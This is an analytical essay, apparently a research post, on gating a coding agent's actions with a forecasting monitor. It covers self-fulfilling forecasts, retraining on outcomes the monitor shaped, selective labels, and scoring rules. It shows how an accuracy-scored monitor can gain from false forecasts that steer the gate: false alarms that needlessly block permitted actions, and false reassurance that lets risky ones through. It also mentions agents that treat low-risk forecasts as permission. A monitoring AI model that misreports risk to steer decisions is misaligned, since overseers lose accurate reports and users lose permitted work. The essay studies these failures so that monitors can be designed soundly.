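The top right cell of the table describes an intervention that backfires. Suppose a developer treats any forecast above 0.20 as suspicious and responds by removing the agent's access to a test environment, a copy of the system where it can try out changes. The harm rate is 0.05 when the agent has the test environment and can catch most of its mistakes there, but 0.40 when it has to work directly on the live system.

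Both 0.05 and 0.40 are fixed points. If the monitor forecasts 0.40, the agent loses its test environment and 40 in 100 tasks end in harm, as forecast. A developer who checks the monitor's calibration will find nothing wrong, and may conclude that the agent is dangerous and the monitor is good at spotting it. King and Mertens describe the lack of an error signal as the distinctive problem with self-fulfilling prophecies, because without one neither people nor machines learn that anything needs correcting.

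Merton's bank has the same structure. A low or high forecast of failure is correct if depositors believe it, because they leave their money in after a low forecast and withdraw it after a high one. Palacio-Vera uses two types of people to model how such cases differ from ordinary self-defeating ones. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. In a group of trackers, a public forecast that everyone believes can be correct even when nobody could have made a correct forecast in private, because publishing it settles what people expect.

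Accuracy is no basis for choosing between 0.05 and 0.40, since each exactly matches the rate it produces. The Brier loss is lower at 0.05 (about 0.05, compared with 0.24), but only because rare harm is easier to predict. If losing the test environment made harm almost certain, with a rate of 0.99, a forecast of 0.99 would have a loss of about 0.01, so the harmful forecast would score better. Choosing well requires another criterion, such as how much harm follows from each forecast.

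### Asking for a forecast of each branch

Both problems come from using one number to describe two possible futures. Boeken and colleagues propose asking for a conditional forecast instead, with a separate probability for each value of a variable that comes between the forecast and the outcome. They give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which forecasts global temperatures separately for several scenarios of future air pollution. Its forecasts may affect which scenario happens, but this doesn't make the forecast for any scenario wrong.

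For the migration, the correct conditional forecast is a harm rate of 0.30 if it is executed and 0.02 if it is blocked. The gate compares the 0.30 with its threshold and blocks the migration, and the harm rate is then 0.02, as forecast. Conditioning also removes the ambiguity in the other example, where the only correct forecast is 0.05 with access to the test environment and 0.40 without it. If the developer applies the 0.20 rule to the 0.05 forecast, the agent keeps its access.

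Theorem 1 of Boeken and colleagues gives the exact condition under which this is guaranteed to work. Let F be the forecast, Y the outcome and A the variable on which the forecast is conditional, which here is the decision to execute or block. A causal graph G shows which of these variables may affect which others, directly or through further variables. The theorem is that a correct forecast of Y given A exists in every causal model compatible with G if and only if

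Y ⊥ F | A in G.

The symbol ⊥ stands for d-separation, a property that anyone can check by tracing the paths in the graph. Here it means that A carries the whole effect of the forecast on the outcome, and that no hidden common cause links A to the outcome. When the condition holds,

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

so once we know whether the action ran, the forecast makes no further difference to the chance of harm. Boeken and colleagues call this forecast-invariance. P(Y | A) is then the one correct forecast, and it stays correct when the forecaster announces it.

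To prove the other direction, they suppose that the forecast can affect the outcome by a path that avoids A, and construct a model in which the outcome always contradicts the forecast. In the migration example, harm might occur at a rate of 0.02 whenever 0.30 appears anywhere in the conditional forecast, and at a rate of 0.30 otherwise, so no forecast can be correct. The theorem concerns only what the graph alone can guarantee. A particular model with such a path may still have a correct forecast, as the election example does.

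### Does a monitor meet the condition?

With a bare gate, the forecast affects events only by determining whether the action runs, so its whole effect passes through A. This holds even if the contents of the migration influence both the forecast and the outcome, provided that the monitor can see them and makes its forecast for this particular migration. Boeken and colleagues extend their results to forecasts that depend on such features.

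The condition fails if the agent can read the forecast. Suppose the gate will allow a low-risk migration, and the agent checks each batch of rows only if it sees a forecast of at least 0.05. The risk is 0.04 with the checks and 0.08 without them. If the monitor forecasts 0.04 for the executed branch, the agent skips the checks and the risk is 0.08. If the monitor forecasts 0.08, the agent makes the checks and the risk is 0.04. The conditional forecast then has the same problem as the unconditional one. The example seems plausible, because some agents in Zhao and colleagues' runs treated a zero-risk forecast as permission to go ahead.

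Explanations cause similar trouble in the blocked branch, where the risk depends on what the agent learns from the denial. One remedy is to condition on more variables, which Boeken and colleagues allow by letting A be a set. A monitor could then forecast the harm if the gate blocks the migration with a warning about backups, and separately the harm if it blocks with no reason given. But the number of branches grows quickly. If the agent sees the forecast itself, the monitor has to predict what would happen after every value it might show.

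People who can overrule the gate create a less obvious failure. Suppose half of the migrations that look alike to the monitor have a recent backup it can't see. Their risk is 0.05 and the risk of the others is 0.55, which averages to 0.30. A user who knows about the backups reviews every migration with an executed-branch forecast above 0.10 and lets only the backed-up ones run. If the forecast is above 0.10, the migrations that run therefore have a harm rate of 0.05. If it is 0.10 or less, they all run and the rate is 0.30. No forecast for the executed branch matches what happens in it, even though the forecast acts only through the decision to execute or block. The backups are a hidden common cause, which the theorem's assumptions exclude, because they affect both which migrations run and which lose data. The monitor could still correctly forecast the 0.30 rate that would result if all these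 migrations ran, but the records of reviewed migrations would appear to contradict it.

Even when the condition holds, outcomes can confirm only part of a conditional forecast. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast observationally correct if it is right for every branch that has some chance of occurring once the monitor has made the forecast, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the branches that have no chance of occurring. With a strict gate, one branch always has no chance. Suppose a forecast that gives a 0.30 chance of harm if the migration is executed and 0.02 if it is blocked is correct in both senses. A forecast of 0.90 and 0.02 would still be observationally correct, because the gate would block the migration either way and harm would follow at a rate of 0.02.

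The same goes for a harmless migration with a risk of 0.01. If the monitor forecasts 0.90 for the executed branch, the gate blocks the migration, and the agent wastes time finding another way to do the task. As long as the monitor's forecast for the blocked branch is right, every recorded outcome will be consistent with it.

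## Retraining a monitor on outcomes it has shaped

When a model's forecasts stop matching events, its developers usually retrain it on recent data. For a monitor with a gate, the previous version helped produce those data, and the new version will help produce the data for the next retraining.

The standard theory of this loop comes from *Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues, whose title Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later reused for their survey. In its notation, θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that follows from deploying that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data would be the same whatever θ was. Perdomo and colleagues drop that assumption and judge a model by its average loss on the data it brings about, which they call its performative risk:

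PR(θ) = expected loss of model θ on data from D(θ).

The model appears twice in this definition, because changing it changes both the forecasts and the events that they are about. Retraining deals with only one of these at a time. The developer deploys the current model θₜ, collects data from D(θₜ), and chooses the next model to fit those data:

θₜ₊₁ = the model with the lowest expected loss on data from D(θₜ).

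A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it has shaped returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer can check stability with data from a single deployment, but checking optimality requires knowing what outcomes every other model would have led to.

### An example with one number

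Suppose a monitor gives a single forecast θ for all database migrations. There is no hard threshold. Instead, a person checks the agent's work before it runs, and checks more carefully when the forecast is higher, so the harm rate is

q(θ) = 0.30 − 0.5θ.

With no monitor, 30 per cent of migrations lose data, so the first version forecasts 0.30. People respond by checking more, which lowers the rate to 0.15. The developer retrains on the new records and the second version forecasts 0.15, but people now check less and the rate rises to 0.225. The next version forecasts 0.225, which leads to a rate of 0.1875, and with further retraining the forecasts settle at 0.20. That forecast is correct because it produces a rate of 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20.

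It does not have the lowest loss, however. The expected Brier loss is the event's own uncertainty, q(1 − q), plus the penalty for error, (θ − q)². Substituting the formula for q gives

PR(θ) = 2θ² − 1.1θ + 0.30,

which is lowest at θ = 0.275.

| Monitor | Forecast | Harm rate that follows | Penalty for error | Event's uncertainty | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.1275 | 0.150 |
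| Stable | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.160 |
| Optimal | 0.275 | 0.1625 | 0.0127 | 0.1361 | 0.149 |

The optimal monitor overstates the risk by more than 11 percentage points. The overstatement makes people check more carefully, which makes harm rarer and therefore easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the penalty for being wrong. The gain is especially large relative to the penalty when the exaggeration is small. Raising the forecast from 0.20 to 0.21 adds about 0.0002 in error and removes about 0.003 in uncertainty.

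Retraining also made things worse in this example. The first version's forecasts were wrong, but it had a lower loss than the stable version and led to fewer lost databases. A developer who corrected the forecasts until they matched events would have raised the harm rate from 15 to 20 per cent.

In this case the distortion happens to make people safer, but nothing in the loss refers to safety. Perdomo and colleagues use a more neutral example, a biased coin that becomes more biased as the forecast becomes more confident. Suppose the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time after a forecast of 50 per cent, and each further point in the forecast adds a tenth of a point to that rate. The stable forecast is about 72.2 per cent, which matches the rate it produces. The optimal forecast is 75 per cent, which produces a true rate of 72.5 per cent. Here too the best-scoring forecast is higher than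 the true rate, because raising the forecast makes the outcome more certain.

Ordinary retraining would not find the forecast of 0.275 for the migrations. If a developer deployed a monitor that forecast 0.275, the records would show a harm rate of 0.1625, and the next version would forecast 0.1625. To reach 0.275 and stay there, a training method has to compare the losses of different deployed monitors, or estimate how events respond to forecasts and use that estimate. Researchers have developed many such methods, and Kehrenberg and colleagues consider optimality the more desirable target in most cases because the loss is lower. It seems to me the wrong target for a monitor, because people rely on its forecasts being true.

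### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

ε < γ/β.

- ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far the distribution can move when the model changes by a given amount. The distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, counting the probability moved and how far it has to go.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model. If the loss were nearly flat there, a slight change in the data could send the best model a long way.
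- β is the smoothness of the loss, a maximum for how fast its slope changes as the model or the data change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if that number is below 1. For the Brier loss, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In the migration example, ε is the steepness of the response, 0.5. The successive forecasts of 0.30, 0.15, 0.225 and 0.1875 are 0.10, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125 away from the stable forecast of 0.20. The distance halves each time, which matches the theorem's upper bound of 0.5.

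A second theorem limits the gap between stable and optimal models to 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. This bound guarantees a small gap only when events respond weakly to forecasts. In the example, the bound is 0.5, while the actual gap is 0.075.

Now suppose people react more strongly, so that the harm rate is 0.50 − 1.5θ, or zero where that would be negative. The correct forecast is still 0.20, but retraining moves the monitor away from it because each version overcorrects for the one before. A monitor that starts at 0.22 goes to 0.17, then 0.245, 0.13 and 0.30, and ends up alternating between 0 and 0.50.

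Retraining in smaller steps can fix this. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a variant of retraining that discourages large changes between versions. If each new forecast moves only halfway towards the latest harm rate, the forecast in the steep example goes from 0.30 to 0.175, 0.206 and then 0.198, and settles.

Neither result applies to a hard gate, because the harm rate jumps at the threshold. Perdomo and colleagues give a case in which the event never happens if the forecast is at least one half and always happens otherwise, so retraining makes the forecast alternate forever between 1 and 0. Forecasts for the gated migration also alternate, between 0.30 and 0.02. If the developer retrained every month, migrations would be safe one month and dangerous the next.

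For the gate that blocks at random between forecasts of 0.05 and 0.15, a forecast of about 0.116 would be correct, but simple retraining won't settle there either. Across that range the harm rate falls by 0.28 while the forecast rises by 0.10, a steepness of 2.8. To bring the steepness below 1, the developer would have to make the range wider than 0.28, for instance from 0.05 to 0.35. Retraining would then settle at about 0.18, and the gate would block this dangerous migration only 43 per cent of the time.

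### What later work relaxed

The original theorem makes several assumptions that a language-model monitor doesn't meet, and later researchers have weakened most of them. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe proofs that retraining still converges when developers update the model a little after each new data point, whether they deploy every update or make several before deploying. Other proofs don't assume convexity, which large neural networks lack, but they guarantee only that the model ends up where small adjustments would hardly improve its fit to the data it has shaped.

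*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as depending on a model's predictions rather than its parameters. This is closer to a monitor's situation, since an agent responds to the monitor's forecasts, not its weights. It also makes the convexity condition easier to satisfy, because the condition then applies to the loss as a function of the predictions.

Perdomo and colleagues also assumed that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. An agent that learns from its denials violates this assumption, because the same monitor deployed in March and again in June would be monitoring an agent that had changed. Later work lets the new data depend on both the model and the previous data, and shows that retraining still converges if both influences are weak enough. Versions of this result for neural networks and for changing environments still require some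 limit on how strongly the data respond to the model.

Fybish and Susnjak note that retraining can converge on different models depending on where it starts, and may even converge on one that maximises performative risk. The agent that loses its test environment is a simple example of dependence on the starting point, since a monitor that starts at either 0.05 or 0.40 stays there after retraining.

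Evidence from real deployments is scarce. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has built a dataset by deploying many models and recording the response to each. Most experiments add an invented response to an existing dataset, for example by assuming that loan applicants adjust their finances by a fixed formula. These experiments test the algorithms, but they can't show how strongly a coding agent or its users respond to a monitor.

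### The outcomes that blocking removes

The alternation between 0.30 and 0.02 arises because the developer treats the result of the revised migration as the result of the original. Fybish and Susnjak describe the same mistake with hospital models that predict which patients will be readmitted. If a high forecast leads to extra care that keeps a patient out of hospital, a model retrained on that result underestimates the risk for similar patients who don't get the care.

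Keeping the two branches separate avoids this. Boeken and colleagues prove that a single round of retraining yields correct conditional forecasts if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision to execute or block, and if both branches have some chance of occurring whatever the monitor forecasts. Further retraining leaves these forecasts unchanged. The resulting model is also performatively optimal if the loss counts only the error in the forecasts and excludes the event's own uncertainty.

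A strict gate breaks the second condition, so the records contain no executed outcomes for actions above the threshold.

Suppose bulk edits to customer records once caused harm 20 per cent of the time. The monitor learned this rate and forecasts 0.20, so a gate with a threshold of 0.10 blocks all of these edits. Then the developer upgrades the agent, and the true rate falls to 2 per cent. An accurate forecast would now be 0.02, and the gate would let the edits through. But because none of them runs, there are no new outcomes to train on, and retraining leaves the forecast at 0.20. The gate keeps blocking the edits, even though 98 of every 100 would do no harm.

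Retraining corrects forecasts that are too low, but only after harm has occurred. If the monitor forecasts 0.05 for a class of actions with a true rate of 0.20, the actions run, some cause harm, and the next version raises its forecast. Over time, the remaining errors are therefore mostly unnecessary blocks.

Bad luck alone can cause the gate to permanently block a class of actions it should allow. Suppose a new class has a true harm rate of 0.08, low enough to allow, and the monitor sets its forecast to the harm rate in the first ten cases. There is a 19 per cent chance that at least two of the ten end in harm. The forecast is then 0.20 or more, and the gate blocks the class from then on, so no new outcomes can correct the forecast. A class with a true rate of 0.20 has a 38 per cent chance of looking safe after ten cases, but the gate continues to allow it, so later cases will reveal the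 error.

The problem should be less severe for a language model, because what it learns about one class of actions can affect its predictions about others. If the upgraded agent also does better at single edits, which the gate allows, the monitor may predict better results from the agent's bulk edits. It is hard to tell how reliable that prediction is without executing some bulk edits.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a medical parallel involving ECMO, a demanding treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In the example, a hospital withholds ECMO from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO later improves enough to help these patients, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receives it.

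### Research on selective labels

Statisticians and computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge grants release. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. It also notes that medical researchers had long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients receive the test that would settle the diagnosis.

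Selective labels affect evaluation as well as training. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a benchmark built from selectively labelled data measures a model's error only on the cases that past decisions allowed. A developer who tests the monitor only on executed actions may find it perfectly calibrated even if its forecasts for blocked actions are ten times too high.

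Statisticians usually correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the observed cases that most resemble the missing ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail here, even when the data include everything that influenced the decision. Reweighting needs at least a few observed cases of each kind, and if a gate blocks every bulk edit, there are no observed outcomes of bulk edits to reweight.

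*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers by assuming that similar cases always have some chance of either decision, and that no unrecorded factor links the decision to the outcome. Without such assumptions, the data may support only a range. For example, if a gate blocks 10 per cent of actions and 1 per cent of the rest cause harm, the harm rate without the gate could be from 0.9 per cent, if all the blocked actions were harmless, to 10.9 per cent, if they were all harmful.

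*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) covers missing data and the retraining loop together. In one of its examples, a decision-maker accepts every case that scores at least zero and retrains only on accepted cases. After any model from a certain range is deployed, the accepted cases all have the same feature and outcome, so the next model learns nothing about the cases the previous one rejected.

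Researchers have proposed several ways to recover some of the missing information:

- Different decision-makers may draw the line in different places. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a defendant whom one judge would detain might have gone free under another. A company could likewise compare customers who use different thresholds. This wouldn't help with the bulk edits unless some customers had a threshold of 0.20 or higher.
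- Experts can estimate what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients whose chance of neurological recovery was never put to the test because of decisions about their treatment. For software, engineers could review a blocked action or run it in a sandbox, although a sandbox may miss harm that appears later.
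- Developers can give less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests this for models that judge whether treatment is worthwhile, and concedes that it leaves less data to learn from.

A developer can also execute a few blocked actions on purpose, which provides the missing outcomes directly but accepts some harm in exchange.

### Accurate models that harm patients

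Using a model can do harm even when it ranks patients correctly. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital trains a model on past records to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, then treats only the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital keeps treating patients who don't benefit while denying radiotherapy to those who would.

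Some invented figures show why the usual checks miss this. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. Patients with slow-growing tumours have a 70 per cent chance of surviving six months, with or without radiotherapy. For those with fast-growing tumours, the chance is 50 per cent with radiotherapy and 30 per cent without. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model forecasts 0.70 for the first group and 0.50 for the second. The hospital now treats only patients whose forecast is above 0.60.

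Medical researchers often judge such a model by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen survivor than to a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.60 before deployment to 0.70 afterwards. The model appears to have improved because the patients with low forecasts now do worse.

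Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group's outcomes get worse. Their formal results cover a simple setting with two groups of patients, one treatment that either everyone or no one received in the past, and a new rule that treats only the group with the higher forecast. If the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, or leaves it unchanged in one, the model is always self-fulfilling. The model is harmful if the new rule takes a helpful treatment away from a group or gives a group a damaging one. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on past data, so high accuracy before deployment does not guarantee benefit.

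They also prove that a model calibrated on historical data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every group, either the treatment decision stays the same or the treatment makes no difference. A model that stays calibrated has therefore not affected outcomes in any group. In the radiotherapy example, calibration fails because the model predicts a 50 per cent chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30 per cent of them survive.

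Retraining would remove that warning sign. A new version would forecast 0.70 and 0.30, the hospital would treat the same patients as before, and both forecasts would be correct. The new model would be performatively stable and perfectly calibrated, with a higher AUC than the original, but patients with fast-growing tumours would still die earlier than necessary.

This argument is theoretical. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data, and in their simulations of artificial populations, AUC rose by more than 0.1 in some harmful cases. But doctors do follow the practice they worry about, using prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Fybish and Susnjak also cite medical research in which predictions about resuscitation affected whether patients survived.

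### From hospitals to gates

Unlike the radiotherapy rule, a gate usually intervenes where the forecast is bad and tries to prevent the outcome. If it succeeds, the monitor's AUC should fall. Suppose half of an agent's actions have a 0.30 risk of harm, the other half have a 0.02 risk, and the monitor separates the two perfectly. Without a gate, its AUC is 0.76. If a gate lowers the risk of the dangerous half to 0.02, the halves are equally risky and the AUC is 0.50. A developer who looked only at AUC might remove a monitor that was working as intended. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn of the same mistake with medical models.

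A rising AUC would be more worrying. In their setting, if nobody intervened before and the new rule intervenes on high-risk cases, an increase means the intervention is doing harm. Removing the test environment from suspicious agents would have this effect. If the agents the monitor marks as suspicious have a harm rate of 0.08 and the others 0.05, the AUC is 0.56. When the suspicious agents lose their test environments and their harm rate rises to 0.40, the AUC rises to 0.75.

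These rules may not hold for a real monitor, which distinguishes far more than two kinds of action. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave richer features and more varied past policies to future work. A blocked agent also chooses its own alternative and may choose differently next month, while a medical treatment is much the same each time. The calibration result applies only to a single forecast of whatever happens, so a monitor that forecasts each branch separately can be right both before and after the gate goes live. Van Amsterdam and colleagues similarly recommend that medical models predict the outcome under each possible treatment.

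Hospitals have one advantage over the developers of gates, because they can see whether an untreated patient survives, and their old records show how similar patients fared with treatment. A developer sees how the revised action turned out, but can learn how the original would have turned out only from records made before the gate existed. Those records become less relevant each time the agent changes.

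Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour testing whether a model helps by giving it to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. A developer could similarly switch the gate on for a random half of its accounts, then compare how much harm occurs and how much work gets done in each half. Such a trial is easier to organise for software than for hospitals, but the accounts without the gate bear the full risk. Their records would also show what happens when actions the gate would have stopped are executed, which can't be observed in the gated accounts.

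## How scoring for accuracy can reward steering

The wrong forecasts described so far came from missing data, bad luck or retraining, but a scoring rule can also favour them. A proper scoring rule guarantees that an honest forecast scores best only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, so the guarantee doesn't hold for a gate.

An ideal monitor helps isolate what the score rewards. It knows every risk exactly, knows how the gate works, and always gives the forecast with the lowest expected loss. If even this monitor scores best by giving a false forecast that changes which branch happens, the scoring rule rewards steering. No real monitor is like this, and whether training makes real monitors more like it is a separate question.

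### One number for whatever happens

Suppose the developer asks for a single probability that the migration will end in data loss, and scores it with the Brier loss. As before, the risk is 0.30 if the migration runs and 0.02 if the gate blocks it. The gate blocks the migration if the forecast is above 0.10.

| Forecast | Gate | Rate of data loss | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Opens | 0.30 | 0.288 |
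| 0.10 | Opens | 0.30 | 0.250 |
| 0.101 | Blocks | 0.02 | 0.026 |
| 0.30 | Blocks | 0.02 | 0.098 |

The lowest loss comes from a forecast just above 0.10, which isn't the risk in either branch. The forecast has to exceed the threshold for the gate to block, but should otherwise be as close as possible to the 0.02 rate that follows blocking. The same forecast is best for every other dangerous action with an equally safe alternative, so it doesn't distinguish a risk of 0.15 from one of 0.95, as with the narrowly randomised gate.

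The gate at least blocks the migration, but the score also rewards blocking actions that the developer meant to allow. If an action has a risk of 0.05, an honest forecast lets it run, with an expected loss of 0.0475. A forecast just above 0.10 makes the gate block it and reduces the expected loss to about 0.026. Running and blocking have equal expected losses at a risk of about 0.027, so the monitor with the lowest expected loss would block every action riskier than that, although the developer set the limit at 0.10.

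### Two numbers, one of them checked

When the monitor gives a separate forecast for each branch, a bare gate always has a correct forecast, but that forecast may not score best. The developer can score only the forecast for the branch that happens, while the gate always uses the forecast for the executed branch. In these examples, the monitor gives its true forecast for the blocked branch, where a false number can't improve its score.

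| Risk if executed | Risk if blocked | Honest forecast for executing | Best false forecast for executing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.02 | Gate blocks, loss 0.0196 | None has a lower loss |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | Gate opens, loss 0.0475 | 0.11: gate blocks, loss 0.0196 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | Gate opens, loss 0.0475 | 0.11: gate blocks, loss 0.0196 |
| 0.12 | 0.40 | Gate blocks, loss 0.24 | 0.10: gate opens, loss 0.106 |

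For the migration, in the top row, honesty does as well as anything else.

The action with a 0.05 risk and a safe alternative should pass the gate. If the monitor reports 0.11 instead, the gate blocks the action and the monitor's expected loss falls by more than half. Because the action doesn't run, no outcome can show that 0.11 was wrong, and a report of 0.99 would have lowered the loss just as much. The logarithmic score also rewards the false alarm, with an expected loss of 0.098 compared with 0.199 for an honest report.

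Write e for the risk if the action is executed and b for the risk if it is blocked. A false alarm pays whenever

b(1 − b) < e(1 − e),

which means that the blocked branch is easier to predict. When both risks are below one half, it also means that the blocked branch is safer, by however small a margin. The developer's threshold of 0.10 then has no bearing on where false alarms stop paying. If blocking leads to a risk of 0.02, the score rewards blocking every action with a risk between 0.02 and 0.10.

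But a branch can also be easy to predict because harm is almost certain. Suppose the harm is a late payroll run, which has a 0.05 chance of happening if the job goes ahead and a 0.98 chance if the gate stops it. The false alarm has the same scoring advantage as before, but now it makes the harm nearly twenty times as likely.

False reassurance is scored on the action it lets through. To let through an action with a risk of 0.12, the monitor has to report 0.10 or less, and the action's outcome then counts against that false forecast. In the table's last row this adds very little loss, because 0.10 is close to 0.12, and the monitor avoids a blocked branch that is much harder to predict. The penalty grows quickly for more dangerous actions. A forecast of 0.10 has an expected loss of 0.01 + 0.8e, which is below b(1 − b) only if e is less than 0.30 and also less than b. So with this threshold,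 false reassurance never improves the monitor's expected score when blocking is safer. In the last row it prevents harm, because the gate's decision depends only on the risk of the executed branch, and an honest forecast would have forced the agent into something worse.

The Brier loss mainly rewards blocking too much when a gate usually has a safe alternative. Retraining on gated records also encourages excessive blocking.

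### Blocked actions that go unscored

A developer might reasonably decide not to score blocked actions, because the result of a revised migration is little evidence of what the original would have done. If the developer adds up the losses, each blocked action then contributes zero. A monitor that reports 0.11 for every action, and so gets every action blocked, has a total loss of zero. An honest monitor can match that only if every outcome is certain.

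Averaging over executed actions doesn't solve this. Suppose half of the actions have a risk of 0.01 and half have a risk of 0.08. An honest monitor lets them all run and has an average loss of about 0.042, while one that blocks the riskier half has an average loss of about 0.010.

The incentive reverses if the developer uses rewards instead of losses. If each scored forecast earns 1 minus its Brier loss and each blocked action earns 0, a forecast of 0.10 for the migration opens the gate and earns 0.75 on average, so the monitor scores higher by letting the migration run. Even an action that is certain to cause harm would earn 0.19. Adding 1 to every score doesn't change the incentive in ordinary forecasting, because the forecaster receives it whatever the forecast is. Here the monitor receives it only if the action runs, so it determines whether the monitor scores best by blocking everything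 or by blocking nothing.

### A claim that no outcome can test

Researchers first studied these incentives in decision markets, where a decision-maker asks forecasters what would follow from each option and then picks one. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. One option has a 0.50 chance of success and the other a 0.25 chance, and the decision-maker picks the one with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. A forecaster that reports 0.20 for the better option and 0.25 for the other steers the decision-maker to the worse one. This halves the chance of success but lowers the forecaster's expected loss to about 0.19, because the loss is computed only on the chosen option, for which the forecast is perfectly accurate.

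*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes a broader model by Yiling Chen and Ian Kash. The decision-maker commits in advance to a rule that turns the forecasts into a probability of choosing each option. A gate is such a rule with two options, execute and block. In this model too, an ordinary proper score doesn't ensure honesty, because the decision-maker sees the result of only the option it chooses.

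No score can make an honest forecast for the untaken option strictly best, even if the score uses the monitor's whole report, including that forecast. Othman and Sandholm showed this, and Boeken and colleagues generalise their result. Suppose two migrations both have a 0.02 risk of harm if blocked, but the first has a risk of 0.30 if executed and the second has a risk of 0.90. The gate blocks both, whether the monitor reports 0.30 or 0.90 for execution, and harm follows at a rate of 0.02. A report of 0.30 therefore has the same expected score for both migrations, and so does a report of 0.90. For honesty to be strictly best, 0.30 would need a higher expected score than 0.90 for the first migration and a lower one for the second, which is impossible.

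At best, an accuracy score gives the monitor no incentive to misreport what would have happened on the branch not taken, but it can't reward the monitor for predicting that outcome correctly.

### Why rewarding honesty also rewards certainty

All the false forecasts above are rewarded because some outcomes are easier to predict than others. A proper score would help if it gave an honest forecaster the same expected score whatever the true probability is, but no strictly proper score does this.

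If the forecast stays at 0.10 while the true probability q varies, the expected Brier loss follows the straight line 0.01 + 0.8q. Every other forecast has its own straight line. Because the score is strictly proper, each line is the lowest only where q equals its forecast. An honest forecaster, who reports q, therefore always gets the lowest expected loss available at that q. Plotted against q, this lowest loss forms an arch, q(1 − q), which measures the event's own uncertainty. Other strictly proper scores have arches of different shapes, but none is flat. Strict propriety therefore makes honesty the best policy for a fixed q, but it also makes some values of q more rewarding than others.

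Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use this fact to show that the best-scoring forecast can be wrong, even when exactly one correct forecast exists. They had in mind oracle AI, systems that answer questions without pursuing goals of their own. Their forecaster gives one unconditional forecast, which can affect the outcome in any way, not just through a decision.

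The proof starts with an extreme case in which the true rate always matches the forecast. Every forecast is then correct, but the expected Brier loss is 0.24 for a forecast of 0.40 and only 0.09 for a forecast of 0.10. If the effect is slightly weaker, so that the true rate moves only nine-tenths as far from 0.40 as the forecast does, the only correct forecast is 0.40. A forecast of 0.10 then leads to a rate of 0.13, so it is three percentage points too low, but its expected loss is 0.114, still less than the 0.24 for the correct forecast. Because a small change in how events respond changes the score only slightly, the same argument works for any strictly proper score and any correct forecast strictly between 0 and 1.

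These cases aren't rare exceptions. For the Brier loss and a smooth response curve q(p), setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives

p − q(p) = q′(p) × (p − ½),

where q′(p) is the steepness of the curve at the best forecast p. The left side is the forecast's error. It is zero only if events don't respond to small changes in the forecast, or if the best forecast happens to be exactly one half. Oesterheld and colleagues derive a general version for other scores and more outcomes. They prove that if someone drew smooth response curves at random, under mild conditions, the chance that a best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 would also be correct is zero. The same equation accounts for the gap between the stable and optimal monitors in the retraining example.

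### An impossibility theorem for conditional forecasts

Boeken and colleagues prove a stronger negative result for conditional forecasts. They consider decision processes in which the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision, so a correct conditional forecast always exists. Even then, an ordinary score applied to the forecast for the decision that is taken does not favour correct forecasts in all such processes.

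Let S(F, P) be the expected score of forecast F when the true distribution is P, with higher scores being better. The theorem applies to any score for which there are two distributions, P₀ and P₁, and a wrong forecast F of P₁, such that

S(P₀, P₀) < S(F, P₁) < S(P₁, P₁).

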